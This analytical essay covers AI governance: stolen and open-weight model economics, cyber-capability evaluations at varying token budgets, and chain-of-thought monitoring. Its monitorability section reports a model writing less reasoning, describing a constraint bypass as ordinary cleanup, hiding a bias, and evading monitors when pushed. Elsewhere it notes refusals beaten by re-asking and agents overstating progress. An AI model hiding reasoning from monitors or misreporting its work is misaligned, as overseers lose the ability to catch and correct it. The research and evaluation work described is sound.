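### What stolen or downloaded weights are worth

Stealing a model saves the cost of training it, but the thief still has to pay to run it. If a model cost $1 billion to train and costs $100 million a year to run for a large customer base, a thief who offers the same service for a year saves $1 billion out of $1.1 billion, or 91%. If each task needs a hundred times the inference, the year's running costs rise to $10 billion, and the theft saves only $1 billion out of $11 billion, or 9%.

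Whoever steals a model also needs chips to run it. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd expected that even after one state stole another's model, the state with more chips and electricity might still come out ahead. Few states have enough of either. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

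If progress is training-led, anyone who downloads the best open-weight model gets its full ability at ordinary running costs, but if it is deployment-led, they get only as much of that ability as they can pay for. Weights are most valuable when progress is distillation-led, because they contain skills that earlier models needed long, expensive inference runs to show. In that case, the weights most worth stealing may be those of an internal model that nobody outside the company has seen.

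Ord concludes that heavy inference would make open-weight models less attractive to users. This is true when the alternative is an equally capable model that is cheap to run, but much less so when it is a closed model, whose customers also pay for inference, usually with a profit margin on top. Open models have in fact become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

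Long reasoning also lets developers use smaller models, which are easier to steal, as Kidd noted. One proposed defence against theft is a cap on how much data can leave the data centre each day. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 28 days to copy a model of that size, but less than three days to copy a model a tenth as large.

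But heavier inference could also allow a tighter cap. A data centre that uses a hundred times the compute on each answer sends out about a hundredth as many answers, so the operator could lower the cap in proportion if the reasoning stays inside the data centre. The smaller model would then take 280 days to copy. It is also not clear that the leading models have been shrinking. Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion-weight class.

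### An attacker who needs only a few answers

The cost of inference protects against people who want to run a model at scale. Ord notes that it does not protect against someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and he makes the same exception for legal thresholds. More models become dangerous when such a person uses them.

Kidd doubted in January 2025 that terrorist groups could pay for much output from a stolen frontier model. For hacking, at least, price is no longer much of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users hadn't yet received, and each attack would have needed only one click from the victim.

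The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices.

A weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness with repeated attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

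chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed model. Ten full runs of GLM-5.2, a slightly older open model, would cost about $460 by AISI's estimate. (One success in ten is thin evidence for a probability, and the simulated network had no defenders. On a real one, the first failed attempt might raise the alarm.)

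Extra inference doesn't always let a weaker model catch up. On the same simulated network, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even with up to 100 million tokens per run. In another test that Woodward and Rogoyski report, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models were able to run arbitrary code using about 20 of the flaws, but Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any. So Ord's exception makes more models dangerous, but not all of them, and the hardest attacks still require a model close to the frontier.

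### How long it takes for open models to catch up

An attacker can also wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a general capability score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

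The gap in hacking seems to be wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in October. Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

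These figures roughly limit how long securing weights can delay misuse. If a company protects a released model perfectly, anyone who wants similar abilities may have to wait between three months and a year for a free download. Those months might matter a great deal to a state competing for a lead, and to defenders, who can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in the meantime. But the protection has to cover internal models too, because Raschka's measure starts from a closed model's public release and the company may have had the ability for longer.

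After an open release, the developer loses most of its ways to stop misuse. It can't ban users, watch what they do or withdraw the model, and people with the weights can often retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Even without retraining, refusals hardly hindered AISI's tests. V4-Pro sometimes declined a hacking task, and the testers asked again.

### Why inference can be spread over many sites and chips

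In a training run, thousands of chips work on one set of weights and have to exchange updates constantly. A slow connection holds up the whole run, so developers want the chips close together. Inference is easier to divide. Each request goes to a group of chips that holds one copy of the model, and the groups don't need to communicate with each other, so a company could put one group in each of a hundred buildings with little loss of performance.

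Each group still has to be large enough to hold the model. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs terabytes of fast memory, far more than any home computer has. Ansari notes that the largest models have historically needed tightly connected clusters even for inference, but sees this changing. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and networks such as Petals split one request across machines in different places. Smaller models also catch up, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

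This makes it harder to track AI development by monitoring large data centres. A regulator who watched the ten biggest sites would see a large training run but could miss the same amount of compute spread over a hundred ordinary sites. If progress is distillation-led, the biggest sites are still worth watching, but the regulator would also need to know what the model was doing there, because a data centre generating training data could look much like one serving customers.

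Chip export controls based on what training needs may similarly let through chips that are very good at inference. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes the American controls of October 2022 as defining restricted chips by their total processing power and the speed of the connections between them. Fast connections matter most in training. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, its chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, so a chip with modest processing power and fast memory can do well.

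*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could run models but not train them. Some existing inference chips lack the operations for backpropagation, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each weight. Under an international agreement, countries could use such chips freely while inspectors concentrated on the rest.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that permitting inference-only chips while restricting others works only if the risk comes from training. If progress comes from running models, the permitted chips would supply the dangerous capability. They would also be useful for distillation, where Gwern expects nearly all the work to be running the model. A developer could produce its training data on inference-only chips and need restricted chips only to update the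 weights.

Ord expects export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, because more suppliers can provide inference than can host a large training run. That seems right for a small group that needs little compute, but less so for a state that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces. If every task takes a hundred times as much inference, a country with enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model can run only 1,000, and each chip it fails to buy is a greater loss. Export controls would then do less to keep a capability out of a country and more to limit how widely the country could use it.

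Export controls on chips would still have to work in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls include no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot shipments through third countries or stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent chips in the cloud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would confirm that a chip is still in an approved place, that its user is legitimate or that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose. Location checks depend least on the source of progress, because they work the same way whether the chip is training a model or running one.

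### Checks on cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies renting out AI chips to verify who their customers are, as banks must. These rules are fairly manageable for training, because few customers want thousands of chips for three months and those who do are easy to notice. They are harder to apply to inference, where customers send huge numbers of small requests, often through software, and an attacker's requests can look like everyone else's. A full 100-million-token hacking run costs only $85 on Opus, too little for spending alone to make a customer stand out.

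In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. This showed that the government could cut off a closed model within days but couldn't choose who lost access. It would have had no comparable way to recall an open-weight model.

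### Ansari's review of twenty ways to govern inference

Better tools for this already partly exist. Ansari's September 2026 review covers twenty ways to govern inference: six monitor it, seven verify what happened and seven restrict it. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, based mostly on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Example |
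|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in production | 15 | Limits on each customer's rate of use |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Secure hardware that certifies which model ran |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer |
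| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The fifteen in the top row are less finished than the label suggests, because the rating means only that a company sells or uses the basic technology. That may fall well short of what a regulator needs. Identifying account holders is one of the fifteen, but it didn't help Anthropic sort its users by nationality in June.

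Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person then checked seven of the twenty. They agreed on five. The second rater was one step stricter on the other two, which were signed records of an agent's tool use and access to a model's chain of thought. With the stricter ratings, the top row would have thirteen entries. Nobody has checked the ratings of the other thirteen methods.

Ansari also judged how well the twenty methods would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen were inadequate in that last case. The second rater didn't check these judgements. The methods do badly against a state that runs the model because nearly all of them need the operator's cooperation, and a state with its own data centre can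 leave them out. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can do the same, with far fewer resources.

Rules on inference therefore still depend on control of the hardware. A requirement to run a model only inside one country, for instance, is only as reliable as the evidence of where the chips are. Ansari argues that this dependence grows as inference becomes a better substitute for training, since a developer can move work from one to the other but needs chips for both. But chip controls can do little about an attacker with $1,000 and a downloaded model. Shortening the time between publishing a security fix and getting it to users is more useful against that attacker.

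## Whether tests at a fixed budget show what a model can do

An attacker with $1,000 and a downloaded model is dangerous only if the model can do real damage with $1,000 of inference. Developers and governments try to find this out in advance with dangerous-capability evaluations. Nearly all of these tests limit the tokens, time or money a model can use, so it can fail a task during testing and later complete it for a customer who lets it run longer.

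### How a dangerous-capability test works

Evaluators start with a harm, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network without human help. They can't let a model attack a real company, so they build tasks that need the same skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps. The 32-step attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts takes place on AISI's range The Last Ones.

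The evaluators connect the model to software that lets it run commands and that summarises its earlier work when the record gets too long. They run each task several times and usually score the results automatically. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of the harder flag tasks, and ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. The model took over the whole network in three of those ten runs.

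A success shows that the model has the ability, at least against an undefended network. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have run out of tokens. It helps to know why failed runs ended, which McFadyen and colleagues recorded in a condition where the software told the model whether each answer was right. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of failed runs had used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, only 1% had. Nearly all the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer, and more tokens would probably not have helped much.

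### How far a test falls short of a bigger budget

Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of inference compute, so the size of the error is easy to estimate. If T is the test budget and U is the user's budget, the model scores a + b·log10(T) in the test and a + b·log10(U) in use. Subtracting one from the other gives

shortfall = b·log10(U / T)

The gap between the test score and the score a user will get does not depend on the starting score a. A model that scored 5% and a model that scored 50% could both score fifteen points higher for a user, so a low score should not reassure an evaluator who doesn't know the slope.

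AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved within 50 million tokens but not within 10 million. Since log10(5) is 0.70, this fivefold increase implies that b for hacking, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, is about 11.4 points. AISI has long used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. A user who allows 50 million tokens exceeds that cap by a factor of twenty. Since log10(20) is 1.30, the shortfall at that slope is about 15 points.

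This calculation assumes that the slope is the same between 2.5 and 10 million tokens as it is above 10 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, but the 8% counts tasks solved for the first time, which may not rise at the same pace as the average success rate. The missing tasks also tend to be the hardest, so fifteen points can matter more than it sounds.

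The formula fails badly for tasks scored only on whether the model completes them. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones until it had at least 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have shown a completion rate and slope of zero, so the formula would have predicted no shortfall. Counting completed steps gives a smoother curve, which is one reason AISI reports them.

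Outsiders often can't do this rough sum because they don't know T. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of benchmark results, including papers, leaderboards, launch announcements and system cards (the reports that developers release with new models). Of these, 42 gave no token limit, including OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The survey mostly covered general benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often developers omit the limit for their dangerous-capability tests.

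### Where scores level off and where they keep rising

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models well past the budgets evaluators usually use. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The table gives the average gain on five benchmarks. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the slopes can be compared.

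| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
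| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third. The slope per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Both slopes are uncertain, because the TerminalBench figure is extrapolated from a small budget increase and the FrontierMath gain is 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0, on twelve problems. On HealthBench, every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

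All ten models that AISI had tested on capture-the-flag hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a multi-step hacking test, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had got stuck early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or try its exploit to see whether it works, but it can't find out whether its medical advice was good. If so, tests with small budgets are particularly misleading about hacking, because a real attacker's model gets the same feedback. None of these experiments covered biological or chemical weapons. Extra compute may help less there, since a model can't test advice about a pathogen without a laboratory,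 but that is a guess.

Evaluators can also overstate ability by giving a model more chances to be right than a user would. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether it was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't. Users with open questions rarely get such feedback.

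An experiment on AI research shows the same danger. METR (2026) ran six expensive agent sessions on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make steady progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR re-measured them. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best measurement will seem to improve even if it has changed nothing useful. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimates that people are better value for money once the budget passes about $3,000, based on a very rough figure of $2,500 of human labour for each 1% improvement.

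### A larger budget also makes progress look faster

Many forecasts of AI progress use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI uses 80% reliability for hacking, and had estimated that the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the 2.5-million-token cap.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, so at the earlier rate of progress, the smaller budget understated frontier progress by about 13 months. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models got more out of the extra tokens.

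The 14-hour figure deserves some caution because the July estimate probably depends heavily on the curve that AISI fitted. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a person 12 hours, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that without the cap the newest models solved too much of the suite for anyone to calculate a horizon. But removing the cap clearly improved results even on single tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the cap, and all six every time without it.

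A fixed token budget shortens a model's measured time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that token use rose roughly as human completion time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so the budget runs out on the longest tasks first. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

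METR tries to avoid the problem by setting its token limits high enough for scores to level off. Its staff also check after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This approach works only while scores level off. METR is also running low on long tasks, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

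### Why a test result gets out of date

A test meant to stay valid has to cover budgets that the model's likely users can't yet afford. Evaluators might leave out attempts that cost $10,000 because no plausible attacker would pay that much. If costs fall about thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, the same attempt would cost about $770 a year later and $59 the year after that.

The shortfall formula can include this. Someone who spends the same amount of money each year can buy thirteen times as much with it, and log10(13) is 1.11, so after t years

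shortfall = b·log10(U / T) + 1.11·b·t

With the hacking slope of 11.4 points, the 15-point shortfall in the earlier example would grow by about 13 points a year, to about 28 after one year.

The thirteenfold figure is closer to an upper limit on how fast costs fall for the model the evaluators tested. It tracks the cheapest way of reaching a given score, which often means switching to a newer model that needs fewer tokens. A single model's running costs fall more slowly. But the faster rate is the relevant one for a government that wants to know what a criminal with $1,000 will be able to do next year, because the criminal can switch models too.

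Developers also change models after testing. Some weeks after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version with the same name. The earlier version had completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and had never completed a second range, Cooling Tower. The newer version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, so the first report was out of date.

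### When to test depends on the source of progress

Training-led progress gives evaluators a natural moment to test, after the training run ends and before anyone uses the model. Results on AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, show the kind of jump they would look for. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Better use of long runs may account for part of the difference, but an evaluator needed access to a new model to notice it, since testing the old one with a generous budget might have revealed nothing.

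When progress comes from deployment, a model can do more after release even though its weights stay the same, because users buy more inference and other companies build better software around it. The developer's original test therefore understates the risk by more each month. Evaluation is still worth paying for, but more of the money has to go to tests with large inference budgets and to testing after release.

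If progress comes through distillation, the public release is a poor time to test a model, because the company may already have spent months using a more expensive system that is at least as capable. Evaluators would need to test that system before the company starts relying on it internally, and at the company's own budgets, which may be far larger than any customer's. METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, so readers of its published figures would get no warning of such a system.

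If language models follow AlphaGo Zero's pattern, in which each new network without search was weaker than the old one with search, a model's score at a hundred times the usual budget is a rough ceiling on what the next round of distillation can put into the weights. Evaluators could then also use expensive tests of this year's model to learn about next year's cheap one, even if no customer would ever run this year's model at that budget.

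### Several budgets and extrapolated curves

Evaluators can test at several budgets with a single long run, by recording when each success came and reading off the score for every smaller budget. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, warns that this is accurate only if the agent would have worked in the same way under the smaller limit. A person with a week for a job plans it differently from a person with a day, and nobody knows how much an agent's budget changes the way it works. Evaluators could check this on a few tasks by telling some agents their budget in advance.

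Developers should report how quickly scores rise with the token budget, along with the scores themselves. If a developer reported "30% at 10 million tokens, still gaining 11 points per tenfold increase", readers could work out how far the score understates what any user they were worried about could get from the model with a larger budget. AISI is also trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets models complete new tasks. That standard would be useful for tasks where scores level off, but not for those where they keep rising.

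Extrapolation could save a lot of money, since the evaluator would pay only for short runs and estimate the rest. AISI is also working on this. Liu and colleagues found that agents' progress slowed during long sessions, so a line drawn through the early results would overestimate later ones, though it would underestimate them on all-or-nothing tasks such as completing The Last Ones. Slopes from older models are also a poor guide to newer ones, which gained more per tenfold increase in budget on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks in the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. Extrapolated scores therefore seem good enough to decide which tasks deserve a longer run, but too uncertain to clear a model for release.

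### Declared limits and repeat tests

Caparelli Piochi proposes a declared maximum budget, backed by signed technical specifications and audit logs. This would remove the need to guess U, but only for a single call to the model. One job by an agent can involve hundreds of calls, as the same poster points out. If the declared limit is 50,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 400 calls can use 20 million tokens without exceeding it.

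A limit on the whole job would be more relevant but much harder to enforce, because a customer can split the job up or spread it over several accounts. For open-weight models, the proposal is to state the limit on the model card (a short public description of the model), but people who download the model can ignore it. A declared maximum is still useful as a minimum for the test budget, because an evaluator who stops below it has tested less than the developer is selling.

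Repeated tests account for changes over time better than any single test can. Evaluators could use the test budget to decide when to retest. If they spent ten times what a likely attacker can afford today, and costs fall thirteenfold a year, that margin runs out after about 11 months. A hundredfold margin lasts a little under two years. Evaluators should retest sooner if the model or the software around it improves, or if there is evidence that attackers are spending more than expected.

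Repeating a test is most useful when someone can act on the result. After an open-weight release, a bad result can only be used to warn defenders, so the test before release has to allow for all later falls in cost. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, allowing for two years would mean testing at about 170 times the attacker's budget.

### Whether outside evaluators can afford it

The main objection to all this is the expense. An attacker needs one success on one target, while an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each:

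cost of a test = tasks × runs per task × cost per run

Testing models on hacking is still inexpensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 in March 2026, and none cost more than $60. Five runs on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600. Ten runs on The Last Ones would cost $850 at the $85 a run that AISI quoted for Claude Opus. An early estimate for Mythos Preview was far higher, at $12,500 an attempt, but Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that it priced every token as output. Much of an agent's token count is input, which is cheaper.

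If cost rises in proportion to tokens, the capture-the-flag tests would cost about $360,000 per model at a hundred times the budget and $3.6 million at a thousand times. Few outside evaluators could pay that for every release. Testing models on AI research is already expensive. METR's NanoGPT work cost more than $10,000 for only six sessions. In most of them, experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so cheaper tokens wouldn't have lowered the total much, though METR thinks a more efficient set-up would.

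Even the evaluators may not know what a given result cost to produce. Ord asked METR what its time-horizon runs cost, expecting a simple answer, and learned that there wasn't one. An evaluator who keeps running a model until its scores level off pays for many tokens that make no difference to the result, so the total cost is a poor guide to what a user would need to spend.

Staff time may limit testing before money does. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR skips some models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

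Evaluators could save a lot of compute by running every task at a moderate budget, then extending only the failed runs that had used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, with feedback, that would have been 13% of all runs. Developers will probably have to supply the compute for the largest budgets, because they already have the chips and often the cheapest access to their own models. Outside evaluators should still choose the tasks and decide when to stop, because a developer that wants a low score can get one by setting a small budget.

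## Whether models' reasoning stays readable enough to monitor

No test before release can cover everything a model will later do, so developers also monitor models in use, often by having another model read the chain of thought. Of the five agendas, monitoring depends most directly on whether progress comes from training or from inference. The monitor has more to read if a model improves by writing out more reasoning, but may have less if the model improves by doing more of its reasoning inside the network.

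Researchers track two warning signs. The first is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). A monitor may never see reasoning that the model doesn't need to write. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A model with that skill could leave out reasoning that would alert a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had very little of this control, but its next major model had a lot more.

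### Little control in March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* covers 13 reasoning models and a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is

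controllability = chains of thought that follow the instruction / all chains of thought

Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the problem wasn't that they misunderstood it.

OpenAI tests how well models can control their reasoning text by giving them harmless instructions, such as to write in lowercase or leave out a certain word. The theory is that a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request would also struggle to keep out a plan. These tests could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide a plan, because models control some features of their text better than others. A better test would use models that were pursuing bad goals of their own, but OpenAI didn't have any to test.

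Across two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, though the effect tapered off at the larger sizes. Longer reasoning and RL both reduced control. In one open-weight model with 7 billion weights, controllability fell more than tenfold during RL on mathematics. A forum summary of the research, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, adds that models had less control on harder tasks and when they needed the chain of thought to answer correctly.

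These results were good news for anyone who wanted progress to come through written reasoning. Bigger models were slightly less monitorable, while longer reasoning and more RL seemed to preserve monitorability. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring for now. But it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low, and it promised to report controllability for future frontier models.

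### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card includes OpenAI's own measurements and some by AISI:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains that followed the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
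| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The OpenAI row covers chains of similar length because short chains are easier to control, and Astra's tend to be short. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 1.7% on the same measure. In one example, OpenAI asked for reasoning in alternating upper- and lower-case letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing the instruction and then failed to follow it, while Astra wrote out a correct physics calculation in the required style.

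The last row is a time horizon, measured by how long the problems take people. It rose 8.6-fold, or about three doublings, in one step. AISI warns that the estimate may be too high, since some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. In a post that Constantin quotes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

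OpenAI also measured monitorability directly, using the G-mean² score from its 2025 work and GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Astra's chains often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty than Sol's. At the medium reasoning setting, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, its monitorability score was lower on almost every test.

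Epoch AI listed shorter reasoning among the reasons that AI keeps getting cheaper, but shorter reasoning also gives monitors less to read.

On two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length. One test used health questions that included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment.

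A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to quirks in the tests. A monitor that saw everything did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths. When OpenAI pushed both models to evade monitoring, Astra generally succeeded more often than Sol.

AISI could usually follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. People outside OpenAI normally see only summaries of the reasoning, and on long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of those summaries were missing. AISI had little time for its tests and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

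OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The forum essay *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring the chain of thought. A model that wrote less about its misbehaviour might get fewer flags without behaving any better.

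Astra isn't an isolated case. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

### What pre-training, RL and copied reasoning each do

In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how pre-training, architecture, RL and training on data generated by other models affect no-CoT capability and controllability.

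They found that models with lower base-model perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. This makes sense because a base model in pre-training has to predict the next token without making notes first, so any calculation that improves the prediction has to happen inside the network. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous draganover (2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated, and wants every frontier developer to publish its models' perplexities alongside their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done.

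A correlation across successive models can't show that perplexity alone explains how capable models are without a chain of thought, because newer models differ in many other ways. But if the link holds, the revival of pre-training in 2026 was bad for monitoring, because capability without a chain of thought should have been rising faster.

The November study revises the March study's finding on RL. According to the summary in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), controllability rose during RL in Astra-class models, whereas OpenAI had found in March that it fell more than tenfold.

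Both results can be right, because the March result came from a small model that practised only mathematics, while frontier models also learn to use tools, work with other AI systems and talk to people. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RL can make reasoning more monitorable, but that the gain depends on the training data and is separate from any gain in capability. So the effect OpenAI measured in March was probably specific to that model and its training tasks, and RL in general may increase or decrease control.

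Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, suggests how broader training might make models' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the chain of thought, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But modern models mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls, many of which developers have to supervise. The boundary between the text developers grade and the text they leave alone has therefore become less clear.

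A model's reasoning may become misleading even if developers grade only its final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the ones before it, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a fix for each problem, so developers may be able to reduce both effects.

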